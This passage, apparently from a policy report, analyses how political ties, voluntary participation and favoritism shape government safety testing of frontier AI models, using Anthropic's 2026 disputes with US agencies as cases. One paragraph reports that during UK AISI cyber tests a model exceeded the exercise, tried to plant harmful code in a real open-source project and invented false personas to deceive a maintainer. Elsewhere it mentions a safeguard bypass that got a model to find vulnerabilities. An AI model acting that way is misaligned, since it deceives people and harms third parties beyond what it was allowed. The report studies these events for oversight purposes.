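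The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but saw "no causal connection" between that advocacy and the exclusion. His evidence was that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it and seeking more business, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract clause.

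Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring intentional subversion and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The judges also disagreed about motive, and Katsas's timeline doesn't fully settle that question. A refusal can trigger a punishment that older resentments make more severe, and a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went well beyond replacing a supplier. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavored the company partly because it had not supported Trump.

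The second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

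The procurement dispute also bears on testing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why such testing would fail to catch hidden biases or changes in behavior. Officials declared a security risk without relying on the best technical evidence they had. The NSA, whose director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, is part of the Pentagon. If the NSA reported that a Claude model was unusually dangerous, an outsider would have to consider whether the Pentagon's court fight with Anthropic had influenced the report.

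Senior officials' hostility toward a developer does not necessarily extend to technical staff. News reports in the court record indicate that the NSA began using Mythos in the spring of 2026, while its parent department was removing Claude from its systems. Employees of rival developers OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

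The other developers still had reason to see the episode as a warning. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment before signing its own classified contract, and again after the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm its motives, but a developer that fears retaliation may accept tests or test results that it would otherwise contest.

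### Ties in Britain and elsewhere

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on former employees of AI developers for much of its expertise. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. People with this background know how frontier models work and which steps a company might skip. They may also have former colleagues, and sometimes shares, in the companies they test.

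Developers also help fund the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 to support research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers at launch included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI added about £5.6 million in 2026. The project pays outside researchers rather than the institute's testers, so a developer cannot cut the testing budget by withdrawing. But the funding gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with companies that already decide whether it gets access to their models.

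The institute's parent department also seeks investment and services from the same companies. In 2025 the British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that covered economic growth or public services as well as safety. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the government founded the institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October and said he would give his pay to charity.

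Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, and argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

When an American evaluator tests a Chinese developer's models, the relevant political tie is the developer's connection to a rival government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February 2025. Outsiders who suspect an American evaluator of bias against DeepSeek can at least repeat the tests, because DeepSeek's model weights are public.

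### What connections have done to enforcement in other industries

The best evidence on how political ties affect a tester comes from older forms of inspection. Simply comparing connected companies with unconnected ones is not enough to isolate the effect of those ties, because connected companies are often larger, older or in more dangerous lines of business, and any of these could explain a difference in how regulators treat them.

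In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied workplace deaths at listed Chinese companies. They counted a company as connected if a senior executive had previously held a high government post. Workers at connected companies died on the job at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. Because the companies might have differed in other ways, Fisman and Wang also compared each company with itself as its connections changed, and they found the same pattern. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where officials' promotions depended on meeting safety targets, which suggests that officials' incentives were part of the cause. Other explanations remain possible, since a company might hire a former official just as it begins a riskier expansion.

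In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer major safety violations at politically connected companies than at others. In years with a fatal accident, the rates were the same. Connections seem to have helped companies avoid costly precautions before a disaster but given them little protection afterward. This matters for AI because pre-deployment evaluation takes place entirely before any disaster, when inspectors face no pressure from victims or a public inquiry to be strict.

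The size of the Chinese effect probably doesn't apply to American or British testing. Fisman and Wang could also measure danger by deaths, which did not depend on the inspectors' judgment, and AI researchers lack a comparable measure.

In *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia found that US companies with long-term political ties through campaign contributions and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement by the SEC, and paid lower penalties when they did. Contributions had a stronger effect when they went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, and lobbying had a stronger effect when the lobbyists had once worked there. Either result would be hard to explain if connected companies fared better only because well-run companies donate more and break fewer rules. The SEC is formally more independent of the president than the AI testers in the Commerce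 Department or the NSA, so its staff should in principle be harder to pressure.

*Is the SEC captured?*, a later study by Jonas Heese, Mozaffar Khan and Karthik Ramanna (2017), complicates this. It examines an earlier stage of oversight, in which SEC staff review company filings and send letters about problems. Politically connected companies were more likely to be reviewed, and their reviews raised more issues and involved more senior staff. Regulators may therefore examine a connected company closely and still hesitate to punish it. In AI testing, the equivalent would be a thorough evaluation followed by a private conversation with the developer and no published finding. An outsider who only counted tests would not detect this.

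Thomas Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take action against American commercial and savings banks that lobbied. These banks were also riskier and performed worse than the others, so good behavior probably doesn't explain the difference. Because a troubled bank might lobby more, Lambert used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect whether a bank lobbies but have no other effect on how regulators treat it. The method is reliable only if that assumption holds, and nobody can fully test it.

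As an illustration, the hypothetical tester from the earlier example flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. A 44.7 percent reduction would lower those rates to about 50 and 3 percent, and the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result would rise from 1.2 to 5.4 percent. The bias in a raw test score is probably smaller, because deciding whether to penalize a bank leaves far more room for discretion than recording whether a model broke into a practice network. Decisions about which tests to run, where to set a threshold and what to publish are more like the bank regulators' decisions.

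Unlike these studies, which compare many companies over years, the case of Tesla, Musk's car company, involves one company and one regulator in a single year. In February 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had several open investigations into Tesla, dismissed about 4 percent of its staff during DOGE's cuts across the government. The dismissals fell heavily on a small office working on automated vehicle safety. In April the agency also eased its rules for reporting crashes that involve driver-assistance systems.

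Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, but that doesn't prove that anyone meant to protect Tesla. The government was dismissing recent hires in many agencies, and the automation office had many of them because it was new. Oversight continued, and in October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using the company's driving software. By then Musk had left the government and quarreled with Trump, so the investigation doesn't show whether the agency would have acted as freely while the two men were allies.

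The Tesla case applies more directly to AI testing than the statistical studies do, because AI testing relies on a small number of specialists. A government could weaken the testing of one developer's models by dismissing a few of them, without anyone altering a test result.

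## Selective participation: who submits which model, and when

Selective participation means that a developer or government chooses which companies, models or versions go through testing. That choice can shape what the public learns. Even if every test is honest and accurate, the results as a whole will mislead people if the riskiest models are missing.

### Four choices before a test begins

In the US and Britain, a developer is formally free to refuse to work with a state evaluator. If it agrees, it chooses which models to submit, so even a company that regularly submits models may hold back its most dangerous one.

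The developer also chooses which version of a model to submit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also saves "snapshots" of a model during training, and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. A tester who received only Fable 5.1 could learn how well the safeguards work, but might badly underestimate what the model can do once someone gets past them.

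When UK AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, it switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, left internet access on and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that one agent in the institute's tests tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented false personas to win a maintainer's approval. The maintainer's side rejected the code. The institute said its setup did not reflect commercial use. A test of the public version with its safeguards on might not have revealed this behavior.

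The last choice is when to give evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators get from zero to more than 20 business days with a model before its release. Those who have to wait for the commercial product can only start testing once the public is already using the model. They also face safeguards that can hide its abilities and usage limits that may prevent them from running enough trials for a reliable result.

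A model tested very early may differ from the one that customers get. In August 2026 the White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Late testing should produce results that describe the released model more accurately, but a company that learns of a serious flaw a few weeks before launch must either delay the launch or release the model with a hasty repair.

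Outsiders usually can't see how a developer made these choices. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers tend to grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. When a test is missing, an outsider often can't tell whether the developer broke a promise or never made one.

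### What the US framework leaves out

Governments also select which developers take part. On August 4, 2026, White House officials presented their framework for voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only a handful of companies attended, a source told Fortune (2026), and those the White House had not invited still did not know what the framework contained. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

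According to the same sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The White House did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A small developer that doesn't know the criteria or the officials applying them can't easily tell whether the government expects to hear from it.

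The word "closed-source" excludes all open-weight models, however capable they are. The White House also wrote into the framework that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main American developers of closed models, while Meta and Nvidia are developing open ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The exclusion therefore treats some American companies differently from others. Meta has spent heavily on its relationship with the president, but there is no public evidence that this explains the exclusion, and the administration had policy reasons for it.

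Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalizing them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. This is a good argument against a heavy burden such as licensing, but a weaker one against a voluntary review of up to 30 days, which developers can decline without penalty.

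Testing before release matters more for open-weight models in one respect, because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. State evaluators can still test an open-weight model after release, as the American center has done with several Chinese ones. The government therefore loses less knowledge from the exclusion than it might seem, but it does lose the chance to warn a developer in time to prevent the release.

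Including open models in the framework would not have brought in the Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3, since it depends on the developer's cooperation. Another source said companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

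Officials told the companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about its scope comes from anonymous sources.

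### The models that UK AISI did not get to test

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved users without first submitting it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The same week, the institute tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

Anthropic said that only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry, including Anthropic. In these statements, neither explained why the institute, which had examined Mythos 5, could not examine its successor. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly,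 2026) reports that the news prompted fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute reportedly would not get these models either. By then, Politico had reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

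A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out." A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

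The official's account leaves some things unexplained. The institute had tested Astra only weeks earlier, although American testers may have finished with that model first. As Ticong points out, the institute had also tested Mythos 5 while the US government was restricting that model to selected American organizations.

The test of Mythos 5.1 may be missing for other reasons. Four weeks before the release, the institute had published its findings about Mythos 5's conduct, and Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its containment and monitoring. No public evidence suggests that the company was avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it, and in October it published its own detailed study of the incident alongside an independent report. But a government request, a security pause and a wish to avoid criticism would all have left the same gap in the institute's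 record.

The Trump administration has since dropped its request, according to the report The Straits Times relayed. But American developers can still decline to share a model, and permission to share one doesn't mean the institute has received it.

### Why silence should count against a model

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper explaining why a voluntary system might still reveal almost everything. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie. If a seller offers no proof, buyers assume the goods are of average quality among sellers who stay silent. Any seller whose goods are better than that average therefore gains by disclosing. Each disclosure lowers the average among the remaining silent sellers, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too.

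If sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers first assume that a seller who doesn't disclose it has the average quality, 0.5. Sellers above 0.5 then disclose, so buyers lower their estimate for the rest to 0.25, then 0.125, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unraveling. In AI testing, quality would mean how favorable an honest test result would be, and developers with safe models would volunteer for testing so they aren't mistaken for developers with dangerous ones.

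Unraveling stops early if taking part is costly. Let c be the cost to a developer of having a model tested. A tested model is then worth its quality minus c, and an untested model is worth the average quality of all the models that stay out. If every model below some cutoff t stays out, that average is t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing by switching, so:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

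At a cost of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4, and 40 percent of models go untested.

Political protection makes silence more attractive. If friends in government will renew a silent developer's contracts or shield it from sanctions, and this protection is worth s, the developer at the cutoff compares t − c with t/2 + s. The cutoff therefore rises to 2(c + s). When c and s are both 0.2, 80 percent of models go untested, and when they add up to 0.5 or more, no developer volunteers.

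Protection also improves the reputation of untested models. Their average quality rises from 0.2 to 0.4 because they now include fairly good models, and the worst models benefit from the better reputation too.

Political protection can also affect developers that don't have it. Suppose that half of all developers have protection worth s = 0.2 and outsiders can't tell which ones. Let m be the average quality of all withheld models. Unprotected developers withhold a model if its quality is below c + m, and protected developers do so if it is below c + s + m. Solving for m gives about 0.32. Unprotected developers then withhold 52 percent of their models instead of 40 percent, because outsiders can no longer be sure that a developer who withholds a model has something to hide.

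| Situation, with a testing cost of 0.2 | Models that stay out | Average quality of untested models | Average quality of tested models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Every silent developer has protection worth 0.2 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Half have it, and outsiders can't tell which | 52% of unprotected developers' models, 72% of protected developers' | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| No protection, but outsiders overrate silence by 0.1 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
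| No protection, and taking part earns a benefit of 0.1 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The last row may explain why so many leading companies volunteer. Free security advice and official goodwill offset some of the cost, and if these benefits were worth 0.2, every developer would take part. But officials can also withhold goodwill. A developer they already dislike may expect little reward for taking part and fear an unfair finding, which effectively raises its c.

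The numbers are invented, and the theoretical model leaves out two features of real AI testing. First, a developer's silence is hard for outsiders to notice when the government hasn't published the scope of its program. An untested AI model might be one that its developer held back, that officials excluded, or that nobody thought worth testing. Second, the silence may not be the developer's own choice. When the White House asks a company not to share an AI model with British testers, outsiders can infer very little about that model from the missing test.

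### Whether people read silence correctly

The fourth row of the table describes outsiders who think too well of silent developers, and there is experimental evidence that people make this mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate.

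If unraveling worked perfectly, the first player would reveal every number except possibly 1, and the guesser would treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, first players revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many guessers were not skeptical enough about silence. The players who withheld numbers behaved sensibly, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the guessers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate.

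The guessers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, and the public seldom gets such feedback about AI. Guessers in a laboratory can learn the true number after each round and play again a minute later, but people may not discover a dangerous ability in an untested model for months, if at all. Rival developers and foreign governments are probably more skeptical than the guessers, since they know the industry and have more at stake. Ordinary customers probably behave more like the guessers.

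An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence." For AI testing, a simple way to do this would be to publish a list of the models that a state evaluator requested but did not receive.

### How voluntary testing can penalize careful developers

A voluntary program may attract an unrepresentative group of participants, a problem economists call adverse selection. The standard example is health insurance that appeals mostly to people who expect to fall ill. In AI testing, by contrast, careful developers join and take on burdens that careless ones avoid.

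Charnock and colleagues describe several problems that giving evaluators deep access can cause for a developer. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or information that would help attackers, the developer's staff have to set up and supervise the access, and a long evaluation can interfere with the release schedule. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison, could probably keep these problems manageable. Even so, a competitor that skips testing saves the staff time and may reach the market sooner.

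Being careful can also hurt a developer's reputation. The public knows how Mythos 5 behaved during UK AISI's tests because Anthropic let the institute test it with the cyber safeguards off. A company that refused such a test might have an equally reckless model and no bad publicity. Ranking developers by the number of incidents testers have reported would therefore favor companies that never let testers in.

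Taking part in testing doesn't reliably protect a developer from the government either. Anthropic said, as reported by Quartz (2026), that US government testers, UK AISI and other organizations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June 2026. According to the company, none had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Within days of the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models over concerns that users could bypass those safeguards. The concerns may have been justified, but other developers could reasonably conclude that months of cooperation with testers had given Anthropic little protection.

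Selection also distorts the government's view of the risks. In the first row of the table, tested models have an average quality of 0.7, while the average for all models is 0.5. Officials who judged the industry by the models they had tested would think it safer than it is, and the error would grow as more developers stayed out.

### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing is quick to set up. The American center needed no new law for its May 2026 agreements with three more developers. A bill covering the same companies could have taken years to pass, and its technical definitions might have been out of date by then. When the center announced the agreements, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the administration as turning sharply away from its earlier hands-off approach.

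Companies may also share more with testers they trust than a law would require. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, unreleased versions, early safeguards, data about its filters, and internal security information. It also said it had changed its defenses in response to what the researchers found. A company that feared prosecution might hand over only what the law specified.

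The arrangement may suit developers too. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that they expect to gain more than they lose.

Voluntary testing is most useful for finding and repairing flaws in the models that developers submit. It is much less useful to an outsider who wants to know which models are dangerous. Trust between a company and the tester makes the company candid, but their close cooperation can make a skeptical outsider more suspicious.

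Arranging access without a law is faster, but it also lets officials end that access without one. In the six weeks after September 1, British testers missed at least one major American model, and the White House asked for further delays, then reportedly reversed itself. No legislature voted on any of this, and no official had to publish a reason.

The case for voluntary testing also relies on developers caring what the government thinks of them. This is true of most large American companies, which want federal contracts and fear regulation. It is less true of a foreign developer, or of a small company whose investors need a product on the market before the money runs out. A company with political ties may value the government's goodwill highly but have it whether or not it submits a model.

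## Favoritism: unequal treatment of similar models

Even when developers submit their models, officials can show favoritism by treating models differently when they are alike in every respect relevant to risk. Favoritism includes harshness toward a disliked company as well as leniency toward a friendly one. It can also be unconscious, as when an official gives a donor's model the benefit of the doubt out of habit.

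One way to apply the definition is to imagine that two developers swapped names and nothing else changed. If officials would have decided differently, the developer's identity influenced the decision.

Unequal treatment can also have innocent explanations. Two models may differ in risk, for example because one developer can withdraw its model after release while the other has published the weights. A tester may make a mistake it would have made with any developer's model. Officials may also be inconsistent, perhaps because two teams use different methods. Inconsistency is unfair to whoever gets the worse treatment, but over many cases it should hurt the government's friends and opponents about equally.

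The hardest part is deciding which differences are relevant to risk. A developer's conduct can be relevant, because the public stays exposed for longer if a company refuses to fix a serious flaw, but how pleasant its executives are to deal with is not. In the summer of 2026, people in and around the US administration gave both kinds of reasons for how the government had treated Anthropic.

### Where favoritism can enter a review

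| Stage | What officials decide | How they could favor a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Whether a model counts as a covered frontier model | Place a borderline model below the threshold |
| Depth of testing | How many attempts to allow and which safeguards to remove | Run a short test that is likely to find little |
| Deadline | How long the review lasts and how long a developer has to repair a flaw | Give one company weeks and another company hours |
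| Reading of results | Whether a flaw is minor or serious | Excuse a jailbreak that they would condemn in a rival's model |
| Remedy | Whether to request a repair, limit access or stop a release | Accept a promise from one company and send another an order |
| Early access | Which organizations may use the model first | Approve a friendly developer's customers more readily |

Favoritism is especially hard to notice when it affects which models officials designate or how thoroughly they test them. If officials never designate a model, or barely test it, there is no adverse finding for anyone to question. An order to withdraw a model is much more visible.

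### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected security partners. The company had already clashed with officials over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

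*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. He said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended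 Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

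The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license for a particular export. The department had previously sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Applying one to an AI model was new, and the legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under either provision, answering a user's question may not count as exporting a model, because the user never receives its weights or code.

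In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that information could include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks.

An "is informed" letter makes favoritism easier because it applies to a single company. Officials who write a general rule have to decide which other models it covers, but with a letter Lutnick could restrict Anthropic's models without deciding anything about OpenAI's.

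On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

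According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. That explanation would not help another developer avoid a similar order.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman because he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

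OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 companies on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, but that accepting it for now was the best route to a wide release within weeks. It also reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws. In trials on two web browsers, Sol found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

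CAISI, as the US testing center was then called, ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light," and the company released GPT-5.6 widely two days later. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." If the official is right, the government made no formal decision about GPT-5.6 to compare with its decision about Fable 5.

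| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| What they used | An order with civil and criminal penalties | A request that OpenAI accepted |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 companies at first |
| Delay before general access | 19 days | 13 days |

Officials treated OpenAI more gently, but the circumstances differed in ways that could justify it. Officials could ask OpenAI to delay its model's release, whereas hundreds of millions of people already had access to Fable 5. OpenAI also agreed to the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Nobody outside the government can know whether officials would have sent OpenAI a similar order if it had refused.

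### Security risk, retaliation or improvisation

The administration's explanation is that Fable 5 was a security risk. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The limits on GPT-5.6 fit this account, since its developer has some of the closest ties to the president. The NSA's reported worries also began before Amazon's call.

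Anthropic's strongest evidence against this explanation comes from giving other models the same tasks as in Amazon's report. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said Amazon's researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

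Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, although researchers who have the report could repeat the comparison on the publicly available models. More seriously, the comparison covers only what the bypass revealed. Officials could reply that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was far more capable than Haiku 4.5, so any gap in those safeguards was more worrying. Whether the models posed similar risks therefore depends on how much a minor bypass raises the chance of a serious one, which Anthropic's comparison did not measure.

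The case that the export controls were retaliation starts with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, though that doesn't show he had any part in them. An administration official told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that everybody had called Anthropic "a bad actor" and that people who had wanted to give it a chance now doubted it. Another source said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix." If officials were harsher because Anthropic's staff had been dismissive, that was favoritism by the definition above, even if nobody meant to punish the company for its politics.

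Other evidence makes a planned campaign against Anthropic less likely. The White House had led efforts to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute, and one of its officials called that dispute completely unrelated. On June 19 President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not consider it a security threat, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported. The controls ended less than two weeks later.

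A US official said the government had acted because Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, and had no plans to extend the controls to other companies, according to Digital Today. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. A refusal could justify harsher treatment, but only if officials would also have demanded a repair from another developer with a similar flaw.

The third explanation is that officials were improvising. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order came before the government could have introduced the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos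 sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "recurring flip-flopping" on the control of frontier AI.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler denied the department had acted because of a phone call. He said it had evaluated the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Both accounts may be true, because strong safeguards can still leave too much risk in a very capable model, and CAISI may have tested them only after the order. An outsider would need the original assessment and its date to judge Kessler's statement.

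Concern about hacking is probably the best explanation for why officials restricted these particular models. Haste explains the 90-minute deadline and the use of a law that fit poorly. Retaliation isn't needed to explain the order, but old resentments may have made officials less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another company. The GPT-5.6 case doesn't rule this out, because members of Congress had already asked about equal treatment by the time OpenAI limited its release, which gave officials a reason to appear even-handed.

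### Records that could settle the question

Those members, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In the letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on and who had prepared them. They also asked whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether it had sent similar letters to other developers.

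The answers would help show which explanation is right. An evaluation from before June 12 that compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and found a serious difference would support the government's account. If officials first compared the models after the order, improvisation would be more likely. Messages from June 11 and 12 about the Pentagon lawsuit or Anthropic's politics would suggest retaliation, as would proof that officials knew of an equally serious flaw in another company's model and did nothing.

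### Trusted partners without criteria

The definition is hard to apply to the choice of early users. President Trump's executive order refers to "other trusted partners" without defining them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners," he listed them in an annex (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). For GPT-5.6, Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer," Quartz (2026) reported. By August, roughly 100 organizations had access under this informal process, which had no published eligibility criteria (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

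Suppose that two regional banks of similar size apply for early access, and officials accept only the one whose chairman raised money for the president. To show favoritism, the rejected bank would have to prove that the two were alike in every relevant respect. That is very hard if nobody has said which respects are relevant, because officials could afterward give a reasonable-sounding explanation based on any difference between the banks, such as the size of their security teams. The lack of criteria doesn't itself prove that officials play favorites.

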